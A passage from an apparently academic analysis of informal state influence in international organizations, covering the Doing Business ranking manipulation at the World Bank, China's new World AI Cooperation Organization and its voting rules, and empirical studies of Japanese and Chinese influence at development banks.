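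It is less certain who wanted the changes. The lawyers found no proof that Kim ordered them, but wrote that his aides were "presumably" acting at his direction. Kim suggested that the aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction, though he also thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. There is more evidence about Georgieva, although nobody claims to have heard her order false data. She ran the decisive meeting and had staff test another method. A week later she went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report and thanked the manager for helping to "resolve the problem".

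The link to the capital increase is mostly inferred from the timing. The most direct evidence comes from Shanta Devarajan, the senior director who had recommended publishing the draft. According to the lawyers, he said Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the negotiations.

### The replies

Devarajan disputed the findings after they became public. He wrote on Twitter that he had never felt pressure to change China's scores, and that Georgieva had told him to check the numbers "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business", a phrase he said the lawyers had left out (reported by Rappler). He also said they had used only half of what he told them. His testimony is central to the case against Georgieva, so the lawyers should have published more of it.

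Georgieva, who had become managing director of the IMF in 2019, repeatedly denied the charge. In a letter that Bloomberg obtained and described in *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021), she called it "simply untrue". She said she had asked the team to check every data point, that it had decided on the changes itself, and that China's rank had not risen. The last point is accurate but weak, because sparing China a fall was also a favour. Her better argument was that she had blocked the Hong Kong option, which would have helped China more. Gulf Times reported that she offered this as evidence of her concern for the data. But the political reasons the lawyers attribute to her would also explain the decision, since Hong Kong had its own place in the ranking and merging it with mainland China would have attracted attention.

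Her supporters also criticized the procedure. According to CEPR, WilmerHale had told her in writing that she was not a subject of the investigation, and she had no chance to check the notes of her interview or answer the findings before publication. CEPR's co-director called for Congress to investigate the effort to remove her. These complaints are serious because the findings put her job at risk.

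Stiglitz (2021), a former chief economist of the Bank, called the investigation "a hatchet job" and disputed the motive. He argued that China was the keenest supporter of the capital increase and that the United States needed persuading. The facts partly support him. Washington rejected the Bank's request in October 2017, the month of the data changes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase*. The deal that members reached in April 2018 also raised China's stake in the main lending arm from 4.68 to 6.01 percent, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank general capital increase to be formalised in October* (2018). China therefore had little reason to wreck the negotiations over a ranking.

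But managers who badly need a deal may try to avoid upsetting any large shareholder, even one likely to agree. China also had a reason to dislike the package, which raised the price of loans to better-off borrowers, including China. Stiglitz goes further and says lowering China's rank would have been the best way to secure the increase. That would make sense only if Washington was watching China's rank in 2017, and he offers no evidence that it was.

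The IMF's Executive Board held eight meetings on the affair and announced on 11 October 2021 that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role. It also reaffirmed its full confidence in her (Taktakishvili (2021), *Statement By The IMF On Its Review On The Investigation Of The*). The headline in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, *IMF board clears fund's director*, overstated this, because the board had found only that the case against her was unproven. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Georgieva the same day that there was no basis for replacing her "absent further direct evidence", but that the findings raised legitimate concerns (U.S. Treasury (2021), *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director*).

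Politics probably helped Georgieva too. The Center for Global Development had predicted that European governments would protect her to keep a European in the IMF's top post.

### Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and an American president

In the 2020 edition, staff altered data for three other countries. Saudi Arabia had complained about its results and was paying the Bank for a large amount of advice, some of it on subjects the index measured. A draft list of the most improved countries put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the economics department, sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms. When the reforms turned out to be genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. One of the changes concerned a tax that the United Arab Emirates also had, so staff adjusted the Emirates' data too, though the country's rank stayed the same.

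Djankov distrusted Azerbaijan's government and had the team ignore three of its reforms, even though an internal check had confirmed most of the country's results. That removed Azerbaijan from the list of top improvers. He told Machen and colleagues that he still thought the decision was right.

These cases make the Chinese one look less exceptional. The Bank had few written rules for the index, so a manager could change a result to please a government or to mark down one he disliked. But China evidently got attention at a higher level. In 2017 both Kim's office and Georgieva took an interest in China's rank, whereas the lawyers found no sign that the president's office was involved in the 2020 changes.

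Other powers' interests could also affect the index. David Malpass, a critic of China whom President Trump had nominated, became the Bank's president in April 2019. Bloomberg found from internal documents that within about two months he was discussing changes of method that might have hurt China. One was to bring back a measure of how easily firms could hire and dismiss workers, which would have lowered China by four places and raised the United States by three. The Bank did not adopt the changes, and it denied that he had pressed staff to affect either country's rank. Stiglitz and other critics of the investigation had some reason to complain that investigators gave Malpass so little attention.

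### How anticipation works

Chinese officials complained to people who could not recalculate the index. Kim asked his staff how China was "coming out", and they asked the Doing Business team. On learning that China's rank would fall, one aide wrote, "I think I'm going to cry." Another warned a colleague that "Jim will not be happy" without a clear explanation and a plan for "the political side". The request had become an instruction from senior management to improve China's number by the time it reached the employees who handled the data. Those employees told the lawyers that they could not challenge an order from the president or chief executive without risking their jobs.

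China needed less access to the Bank's staff than American officials, in Stone's account, had to the IMF's. Chinese officials only had to show that they were displeased and let managers worry about the consequences. The managers may have overestimated what China would do, but the effect on the data was the same. Bank staff had also added to the pressure on themselves. Georgieva said that Chinese officials seemed convinced, from talking to the Bank's China team, that China's rank would improve.

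This makes responsibility hard to establish. The Chinese officials could say they never asked for false data, Kim could say he only wanted information, and Georgieva could say she only asked for a careful check. An investigator looking for an order from Beijing would have found none. The affair became public because team members reported it in June 2020, almost three years later and only after Djankov had left the Bank. A similar favour would probably stay secret in an organization where nobody complained.

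This kind of influence also has limits. China only regained its old rank, and the managers rejected options that would have attracted attention or helped other countries too. The pressure worked on a ranking that staff could change without asking the members, whereas a capital increase or a change in voting shares would have needed the approval of governments with their own interests to protect.

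### The end of the index

The Bank suspended the index in August 2020 and published corrected results for the four countries that December. It ended the series on 16 September 2021, the day it released the lawyers' findings. Malpass told staff that trust in the index was "too severely damaged to repair". Almost 15,000 local contributors had helped collect its data.

The favour that raised China seven places in 2017 also hurt China, because it helped to destroy an index in which China was doing well by its own efforts. After several years of reforms, it had risen to 31st in the 2020 edition, and it would have ranked 25th in the next one, which the Bank never released.

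In its statement ending Doing Business, the World Bank (2021) promised "a new approach" to assessing the business climate. Machen and colleagues had proposed safeguards that would suit any successor, including regular outside audits and publication of the underlying data. Their most useful proposal was to let no one outside the team see the rankings until they were final. Kim's aides were able to ask for a better result on 17 October because they had seen the draft six days earlier. But a president or chief executive could still demand to see a draft, and the Center for Global Development doubted that such safeguards would do much to stop manipulation ordered from the top.

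## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

China largely designed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whereas it had to work within the World Bank as other countries had designed it. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, 29 states signed the founding treaty a year later, and by November 2026 it had 38 founding members. It is the closest existing example of an AI body that China leads, though it is not a small version of an AGI consortium, because it does not build frontier models (the most advanced AI systems of their day). Each founding member has one vote and China has no formal veto, but the treaty leaves China plenty of room for informal influence.

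### From proposal to treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi proposed in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: states should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and they should develop it as a global public good under the UN. China added a plan for AI capacity building in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes these as part of a "flurry" of proposals. Other governments could welcome such documents without committing to anything, but joining an organization brings obligations, including dues.

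Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. China provisionally planned to put the headquarters in the same city, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

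A year later, China was putting more weight on practical help. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities, in order, as capacity building (such as training and joint research), matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. The change probably made it easier to recruit members, because countries like Brazil and Belarus would struggle to agree on ethical rules for AI but can both use training. The treaty still covers governance rules, so China can return to them once the organization is running.

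Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats in Beijing signed for the other six, according to the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻 (CCTV News) in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). A 38th member had joined by November.

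On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, ratified the treaty in a one-sentence decision, printed by the Beijing Daily (北京日报) in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify and was still working to get the organization running, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so two more were needed after China's. Until then, the organization does not legally exist, and its "founding members" are states that have signed up to it.

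### What the treaty allows

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the treaty's main articles for the International Law Blog. In brief, they provide the following:

| Article | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap in access, address risks together |
| 3 | Functions | Six functions, for civilian AI only |
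| 5 and 6 | Structure | A Council of all members takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out |
| 7 | Decisions | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| 9 | Money | Members' dues, donations that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to every state, subject to the Council's approval |
| 15 | Entry into force | After three ratifications |
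| 17 | Withdrawal | At least one year's notice, with outstanding dues still payable |

Article 3 gives the best idea of what WAICO would do from day to day. The organization is to match supply and demand for AI among its members and help them build the skills and institutions to use it. It is also to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to encourage scientific cooperation and joint work on open-source AI. Finally, it is to promote global governance in step with the UN and cooperate with other international organizations.

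None of these functions involves training frontier models or gives WAICO authority to license or inspect the companies that train them. At the 2025 conference where Li made his proposal, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with AI's emerging risks. The treaty includes addressing risks among WAICO's purposes, but the organization's functions resemble those of a development agency, a trade fair and a standards forum combined.

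Some Chinese descriptions are more ambitious. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which expects WAICO to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and how transparent they require algorithms to be. The institute also describes joint responses to cross-border AI attacks and a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, which would need financing. These activities would all fit within Article 3, but they are one institute's account of WAICO's role, not terms of the treaty.

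Magliveras thinks WAICO might even adopt legally binding principles on AI. He points out that the UN is not negotiating an AI treaty. It has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, but neither can make binding rules. If WAICO made binding rules first, he argues, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its own discussions. He is right about the UN, but the functions he lists for WAICO are to align, coordinate and share, and none clearly empowers the Council to bind a member. Governments that joined for training and cheap models would also have little reason to accept binding rules.

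Voluntary guidelines seem a more likely route to influence. The members could agree on a text in Shanghai and then defend it together at the UN. With 38 states, they would make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, a useful start for a coalition but far from a majority.

### The voting arithmetic

The Council must seek consensus and can vote only when "every effort has been exhausted". Any decision requires a quorum of at least two-thirds of all members. In a vote, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

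"Present and voting" normally excludes members who abstain. Other treaties often make this explicit. For example, one reproduced by the intellectual property law site IPPT states that "Abstentions shall not be considered as votes." The figures below assume that WAICO's Council will count votes the same way, though its rules of procedure should settle the question.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes against that block a proposal if every member votes |
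|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Two-thirds of the 29 members is 19⅓, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is only 65 percent of 20. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because 13 out of 19 is just over 68 percent.

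He also warns that if WAICO starts with three members, a single vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if two or three members attended and all but one abstained. If two attend and both vote, they have to agree to pass a decision, and if all three vote, any two can outvote the third, which could be China.

A full Council of 38 could outvote China too. If everyone voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal and 25 to pass one. Thirteen members could also stop a decision by staying away, since the remaining 25 would be one short of a quorum.

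Abstentions could matter a good deal in WAICO because they make a proposal easier to pass, whereas at the AIIB they make it harder. If all 38 members attended and 20 abstained, 12 votes would pass a proposal even if the other six voting members opposed it. A small state that dislikes a Chinese proposal but does not want to offend China will be tempted to abstain, which would help the proposal pass.

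Consensus also protects a minority less at WAICO than it did at the ITU, where about a tenth of the members helped to stop New IP. The same fraction of WAICO would be about four members, who would lose a vote by 34 to 4. They could delay a decision while the Council looked for consensus, but they could not block it. How long they could delay it depends largely on who decides that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. If the rules of procedure leave that to the Council's chairperson, the chairperson will have more influence than the title suggests.

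China has much less at stake in WAICO than in the AIIB, which may explain why it kept a veto at the AIIB but accepted an organization in which it can be outvoted. The AIIB holds billions of dollars of its members' capital, whereas nothing in WAICO's list of functions would let the Council take China's money or make a Chinese company hand over a model. Equal votes also suit an organization that China presents as an answer to rule-making by a few rich countries. If the Council adopted something China could not accept, China could ignore a voluntary guideline or leave with a year's notice.

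### Where China's influence could come from

China's earliest chance to shape WAICO comes from the small number of members the organization needs to start work. The Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and a scale for members' dues. If the treaty takes effect with three members, two of them could settle all these matters. If later changes required the same proportion of votes, changing a rule adopted by two states would take 26 votes in a Council of 38 where every member voted, and 13 members could block the change. China will be there from the start because it has already ratified the treaty, and it will probably supply the first drafts because it is preparing the organization.

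The other signatories can prevent this by ratifying quickly. China could also choose to hold the first proper Council meeting only after many more of them have ratified. Magliveras assumes that the organizers want the original signatories to ratify at nearly the same time, and he treats the low threshold as a way to get started early. That explanation is reasonable, and a body that three states had visibly arranged for themselves would be unattractive to other states. Whether China waits will be some evidence of how it intends to run WAICO.

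The Secretariat will be in Shanghai permanently, so China will have the same host-state advantages that the United States has at the IMF. Chinese specialists can work there without moving abroad, while other members will have to send people, and the poorest may send few. In August SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership. The Council must elect its chairperson with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so that post should go to someone from outside China at least some of the time. The head of the Secretariat is likely to matter more, because that person will work with the staff all year. Both presidents of the AIIB have been Chinese, and the head of WAICO's Secretariat could well be too.

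WAICO's Council will base members' dues on their contribution classes at the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes plus a special one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. A poor state should therefore be able to join for low dues, and its vote will count as much as China's.

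Dues need not be WAICO's main source of income, however. It may also accept contributions from governments, companies, other international organizations and individuals. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organization's purposes. A Chinese technology company could, for example, offer to pay for a training centre that teaches officials to use its models. Even if the offer plainly favoured the company, many members would want the training and few would have a reason to vote against it. China's trust fund at the UN has similarly paid for Belt and Road projects.

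WAICO may also earn money from cooperative projects, which Magliveras thinks could mean charging for services. That income would make the Secretariat less dependent on donors. But if the services relied on Chinese models or Chinese engineers, the Secretariat would depend on China in another way.

China's advantage over the other members is greatest here, because none of them has an AI industry on the same scale. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and included over 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Article 3 describes the platform for matching supply and demand as "among Member States", so unless the Council decides otherwise, a Kenyan ministry looking for a medical chatbot through WAICO would find many Chinese suppliers and no American or European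 ones.

How much control this would give China depends on what it supplies. China's best-known models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, are available as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. China cannot take back a copy that Kenya already has. It would have more power over a service that runs in a Chinese company's data centre, or over maintenance and later upgrades. Chips give it less leverage for now, because American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips to China itself.

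Technical standards could spread along with the products. If the first training courses, tests and procurement guides all assume Chinese systems, members may adopt Chinese standards without voting on them. SESEC compares WAICO's approach to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". SESEC represents European interests that compete with Chinese ones, but the question is fair because most of WAICO's members have limited technical capacity of their own.

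### The Chinese account and the sceptics

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xi said it answered their call and would be "an important milestone in the history of AI development". CGTN (2026) described it as a step towards global governance based on broad consultation and shared benefits, and a way to help poorer countries catch up in digital technology and AI. Guo also stressed practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South when he announced China's ratification.

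This account has some merit. Developing countries have had little say over how a few American and Chinese companies build AI, and the main Western-led forums have not included many of them. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works under the OECD's AI principles. WAICO offers those countries an equal vote and possibly some useful help, in return for modest dues and without requiring them to change their laws.

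Chinese media also emphasize Guterres's presence. Xinhua quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The second remark would be an equally valid criticism of a WAICO in which China made the real decisions, and it is not an endorsement of any particular organization.

Sceptics disagree about what the danger is. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Arindrajit Basu (2026) argues that Beijing's diplomacy is moving from infrastructure and related standards to a broader effort to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. WAICO fits that description well, although China has not abandoned standards, which are among WAICO's functions. Magliveras cites Basu's suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN,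 but adds that this remains to be seen.

Ryan Fedasiuk and Audrye Wong, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, argue that as China's rules and standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export AI while American ones face higher costs and awkward political choices. Their forecast, published two months before the treaty was signed, is plausible, but it describes a loss to American companies, and the same competition could bring members cheaper AI. Their case would be stronger if WAICO's members started to exclude American products, or bought Chinese ones they would otherwise have rejected.

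### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's list of 37 members, compiled before the 38th joined, has 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC repeats a Chinese institute's estimate that together they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone accounts for well over a third of those people.

The list extends beyond China's closest friends. Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba are on it, but so are Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya, which hold competitive elections and also want good relations with the West. Serbia and Georgia joined although both are candidates for EU membership. Vietnam joined despite its long dispute with China over the South China Sea.

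The United States and the other G7 members have not joined, nor have any of the 27 EU states, South Korea or Australia. Magliveras suggests that the EU will never be interested, if only because it already has its own AI law. That can't be a sufficient reason, since China also regulates AI by law and has joined. Most Western governments probably see little to gain from an organization that offers training they don't need, in a city where China has the advantage. The Council may grant observer status to any non-member state, so they could still follow its work.

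Several absences closer to China are more significant. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines are not on the list, although seven of their neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the two biggest investors in AI in the Gulf, are not on it either. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but India, Egypt and the Emirates belong to the BRICS and have not joined WAICO.

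India's absence from WAICO probably matters most in the Council, where China would otherwise face the same large rival it faces at the AIIB. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large enough to object to a Chinese proposal, but in a full Council of 38 they would need ten more votes to stop it.

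## How well the theory fits the cases

Stone based his theory almost entirely on American conduct. If it failed for every other leading state too, a poor fit with China would be weak evidence that China is unusual. Japan is the closest comparison, as another large Asian economy with a leading role in a development bank. It has no veto over most major decisions at the Asian Development Bank (ADB), and it relies on custom to keep the bank's presidency Japanese.

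### Japan at the development banks

Lim and Vreeland (2013), in *Regional Organizations and International Politics*, tested whether the ADB lent more to countries while they held an elected seat on the UN Security Council, as others had done for the World Bank. They studied 24 developing members from 1968 to 2009 and found that lending rose by an average of more than 30 percent. The effect was strongest after 1985, when Japan had become more assertive in multilateral organizations.

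Lim and Vreeland think Japan used the bank to hide favours. Japan's wartime empire had left its neighbours wary of Japanese leadership, and a loan from a multilateral bank attracted less attention than a gift from Tokyo. This matches Stone's prediction that a leading state works through an organization's ordinary business instead of its votes.

The result is less conclusive about who did the favours. The United States is the ADB's other dominant donor, and it also wants votes on the Security Council. *Donor influence in Multilateral Development Banks* (Kilby 2006) studied both governments and found signs of significant donor influence over which countries received ADB money between 1968 and 2002. The main reason to attribute the favours to Japan is the timing after 1985. Security Council members also did well at the institutions where the United States leads. Dreher and colleagues found that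 they received extra World Bank projects. *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that they were more likely to be in IMF programs, with some evidence of fewer conditions.

Japan also seems to have influence at a bank it doesn't lead. Anyiam-Osigwe and Vreeland (2024), in *Japan and the African Development Bank*, studied loans from 1995 to 2015. Countries that received more Japanese aid, traded more with Japan or voted with it at the UN got larger commitments from the bank. They found no similar pattern for the United States, the other large shareholder from outside Africa. These results are correlations, and the bank may have lent more to these countries because they were good borrowers. But the results fit the theory poorly, because the United States could act alone in Africa at least as easily as Japan could,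 yet it apparently had less influence.

### Tests of Chinese influence

The closest comparable research on China concerns China's own money. The chairs of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) rotate among their members, and a chair has some control over the agenda. Chen (2025), in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, found that governments received seven times more in commitments from Chinese government agencies in years when they held the chair, or about $90 million more for the average project. The effect appeared only where both the lender and the recipient had links to their governments. Since a country's turn as chair has little to do with its need for money, this is good evidence that China pays for influence in regional organizations. But it pays directly, rather than overriding the rules of an organization it leads or hiding behind one as Japan seems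 to have done.

The evidence on the AIIB is weaker and mixed. In 2021 Kaya and colleagues found that the bank favoured countries with weak economic ties to China, whereas Huikuri and Shim, with more data, found that ties to China made no clear difference. In *AIIB*, Wang, Tang and Guo examined 273 loans from 2016 to 2024, including some that the bank had not yet approved. They reported that the bank favoured countries economically distant from China and also favoured China's political friends. They work at Fudan University in Shanghai, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate political lending.

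Their results change a good deal with the choice of model. When they tested each measure of closeness to China separately, a country whose trade with China was lower by one percent of its GDP was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to get a loan, and voting with China at the UN also improved a country's chances. When they put all the measures into one model, neither trade nor UN votes had a statistically significant effect on which countries got loans. The only significant measure was how undemocratic a country was, which had not been significant on its own. They also report that countries voting with China got faster approval, but this result was weak and lost significance in the full model. The finding that holds up best is that projects in countries that traded more with China got smaller loans, by about $4 million for each additional percent of GDP in trade.

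All these studies compare countries, so they could miss China favouring particular places within them. Suppose four countries each have a northern and a southern province. Two countries have one Belt and Road project each and the other two have two each, all in the north. The AIIB then funds one project in the north of one country from each pair. Countries with two Belt and Road projects are no more likely to get an AIIB loan than countries with one, even though both AIIB projects went to provinces with Belt and Road projects.

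Kaya, Kilby and Pan looked for this pattern in 435 provinces of 19 countries between 2016 and 2020 (*Geoeconomics of Chinese Influence*, working draft, 2023). AIIB projects tended to follow Belt and Road projects at the province level, but not at the country level. In some versions of the analysis, they also appeared just across a national border from Belt and Road projects. Kaya, Kilby and Pan suggest that China chose a form of support that was hard for others to detect and that it could plausibly deny.

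That may be right, but World Bank infrastructure projects also predicted AIIB projects in the same province, which doesn't show that the AIIB serves the World Bank. Much of the overlap may arise because all three lenders favor provinces with many people and bad roads. The cross-border pattern is harder to explain this way, since World Bank projects across a border had no such effect. However, that pattern did not appear in the first analysis of the full sample, only when the analysis was limited to border provinces or used a different statistical method. It needs to be tested again with the AIIB projects approved since 2020.

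### The scores

China founded the AIIB and WAICO and is arguably the leading state, in Stone's sense, in both. It joined the other organizations after other states had written the rules, and it doesn't lead them. The tests can still show whether China uses informal influence in those organizations, but a failed test there is only weak evidence against the theory.

| Case | 1. Formal share below its power | 2. Control through staff, agenda and information | 3. Override only for vital interests | 4. Restraint otherwise | 5. Influence grows with outside option |
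|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joined** | | | | | |
| FAO and WIPO elections | Cannot tell | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Running of UN agencies, including Taiwan's exclusion | Cannot tell | Fits | Fits | Cannot tell | Does not fit |
| New IP at the ITU | Cannot tell | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 5G and AI standards | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
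| Doing Business at the World Bank | Cannot tell | Fits | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| **Founded** | | | | | |
| AIIB | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits | Does not fit |
| WAICO | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Of the 35 verdicts, 24 are "cannot tell". In the first column, this is because China inherited the voting rules of the organizations it joined, so its votes there don't reveal what it would have settled for. The standards bodies score worst because companies hold most of the influence, and there is little evidence of when the state directs them.

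Doing Business is the strongest case of informal influence and also one of the worst fits for the theory. Beijing is unlikely to have decided in advance that a seven-place fall in a business ranking would threaten its vital interests. But the Bank's managers did the work and took the blame, so China had little reason to hold back. A defender of Stone could fairly reply that the prediction doesn't apply because China doesn't lead the World Bank, but then the best-documented Chinese example lies outside the theory.

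The Taiwan case fits the third test better, though only loosely. Beijing made its interest clear decades ago, and its influence over invitations and individual experts is mostly informal, but the normal rules would usually keep Taiwan out anyway. The case fails the fifth test because China was already getting its way at the World Health Assembly in 1997, when it had far less ability to act alone than it does today.

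The AIIB's voting shares are the most disputable entry, because China took far fewer votes than it had first planned and one could call that restraint. *Shareholding Formulas in International Financial Institutions* (Gu and Liu, 2022) explains that when the founders divided the capital, they measured each economy by giving 60 percent weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent to GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices. This supports the view that China took what the formula gave it, and a state that takes votes nearly in proportion to its economy hasn't made the trade that Stone describes.

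The formula also favored China more than it seems to. The founders applied it separately to Asian and non-Asian members and reserved three-quarters of the capital for the Asian group, which included Russia. A single formula for all members would probably have given China less, because the European members have large economies but had to share the remaining quarter with the other non-Asian members. The veto alone would not justify rating the case "does not fit", since the United States has one at the IMF. But China's veto also covers the choice of president, which Stone would expect China to control informally.

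The AIIB's results on the last two tests depend on each other. Its lending to India and its freeze on Russian projects look like restraint, which fits the fourth test. But China also has huge state banks and could manage without the AIIB, so the fifth test predicts more overriding than anyone has found. If China has been secretly steering loans, both results could be wrong. If it hasn't, Copelovitch and Powers may have the better argument, that a state with other ways to spend its money gets less out of the organization.

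WAICO passes the first test because China has one vote among 38 and no veto. This supports the theory only weakly, since China gave up formal power over an organization that can't yet make China do anything.

### Other explanations

A large enough coalition wins elections when members have equal votes, so coalition-building can explain China's win at the FAO without a theory of privileged access. If China gets influence this way, we would expect it to prefer institutions with many members and equal votes, and to be careful to keep its positions close to those of its partners.

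The Lowy Institute study compared voting positions in the UN General Assembly from 2000 to 2020. It found that China had moved closer to low- and middle-income countries since 2015, while their average positions had hardly changed. On human rights, other countries agreed with China about as often in 2021 as in 2010, although China had become much more active at the UN. China's majorities may therefore consist largely of states that already agreed with it, or whose positions it adopted. That would explain the elections better than Stone's theory does, but not Doing Business, where nobody voted, or the veto at the AIIB.

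China may have wanted that veto because it lacks the trust and the staff networks that informal control requires. The Lowy study argues that China is short of administrative know-how because it spent years outside the UN and then kept to itself once inside. For example, it has few officials with the experience to run the UN's peacekeeping department. Even at the AIIB, China relied on veterans of older development banks to write the safeguards, according to IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*. They knew how the World Bank worked, but they owed their careers to other institutions.

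Stone's theory and this explanation predict different behavior as China gains experience. On Stone's account, China should care less about its veto once it has learned to influence the staff. If it wants guarantees because it doesn't trust the other members, it should keep the veto anyway and ask for one in any new organization where it has a lot to lose. The AIIB's members must review its capital at least every five years, which could give China a chance to let its share fall by giving up its right to new shares. Gu and Liu point out that overrepresented members of the IMF and World Bank have often refused to do this, so China would not be unusual if it refused too, but giving up the veto voluntarily would be much more informative.

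Stone's theory doesn't cover party discipline. In the theory, the leading state gains influence through access to officials, who may be of any nationality. The Chinese Communist Party may also have authority over Chinese officials through their party membership and their later careers at home. If this authority matters much, China's influence in an organization should rise when a Chinese official joins and fall when that official leaves, even if China has few votes there and isn't the host state.

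The evidence for the theory is thin. The best example is Wu Hongbo's removal of a Uyghur activist from a UN meeting, which he explained as defending China's interests. Bob Pickard's account of the AIIB would be stronger evidence if anyone could confirm it. Taiwan's treatment at ICAO and the WHO counts against the theory, because it did not depend on who ran them. DESA would be a good place to look further, though a researcher would have to compare its recent decisions with those made under its pre-2007 heads.

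Alternatively, China may behave like any other large member. The Doing Business team did Saudi Arabia a favour too, Western governments have long reserved senior posts for their own nationals, and Japan's pattern at the African Development Bank looks like quiet lobbying by a big shareholder. On this view, most differences between Chinese and American conduct come from the age of the organizations and the size of the shareholdings, and those differences should shrink with time. Stone would mostly accept this where China leads, but it implies that several members can exert informal influence at once.

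In their draft on the Belt and Road, Kaya and colleagues give two reasons to expect a lasting difference. Outsiders watch a rising authoritarian power more closely than an established one, so visible interference harms China more. Chinese leaders also expect to stay in office longer than American presidents do, so they should care more about future damage to a bank's reputation. The first reason is persuasive. The second holds only if officials are as patient as the government they serve, and the ones who spent months complaining about a business ranking don't seem to have been thinking about the long term.

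For now, the best explanation varies by organization. Coalition-building explains the elections, the Doing Business case looks like ordinary pressure from a large shareholder, and a wish for guarantees is at least a plausible reason for the AIIB's veto.

### The selection problem

The known cases are not a fair sample of what China tries to do, because quiet influence that works usually leaves no public record. They come from staff complaints, leaked documents, proposals that failed in public, and investigations by China's rivals.

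Suppose, with invented numbers, that China attempts 30 informal interventions and succeeds in 20. Only one in ten successes becomes public, because the people involved have reason to keep quiet, while half of the failures do, because the people who resisted are happy to talk. An observer would know of two successes and five failures, and would conclude that China usually fails when it succeeds two-thirds of the time.

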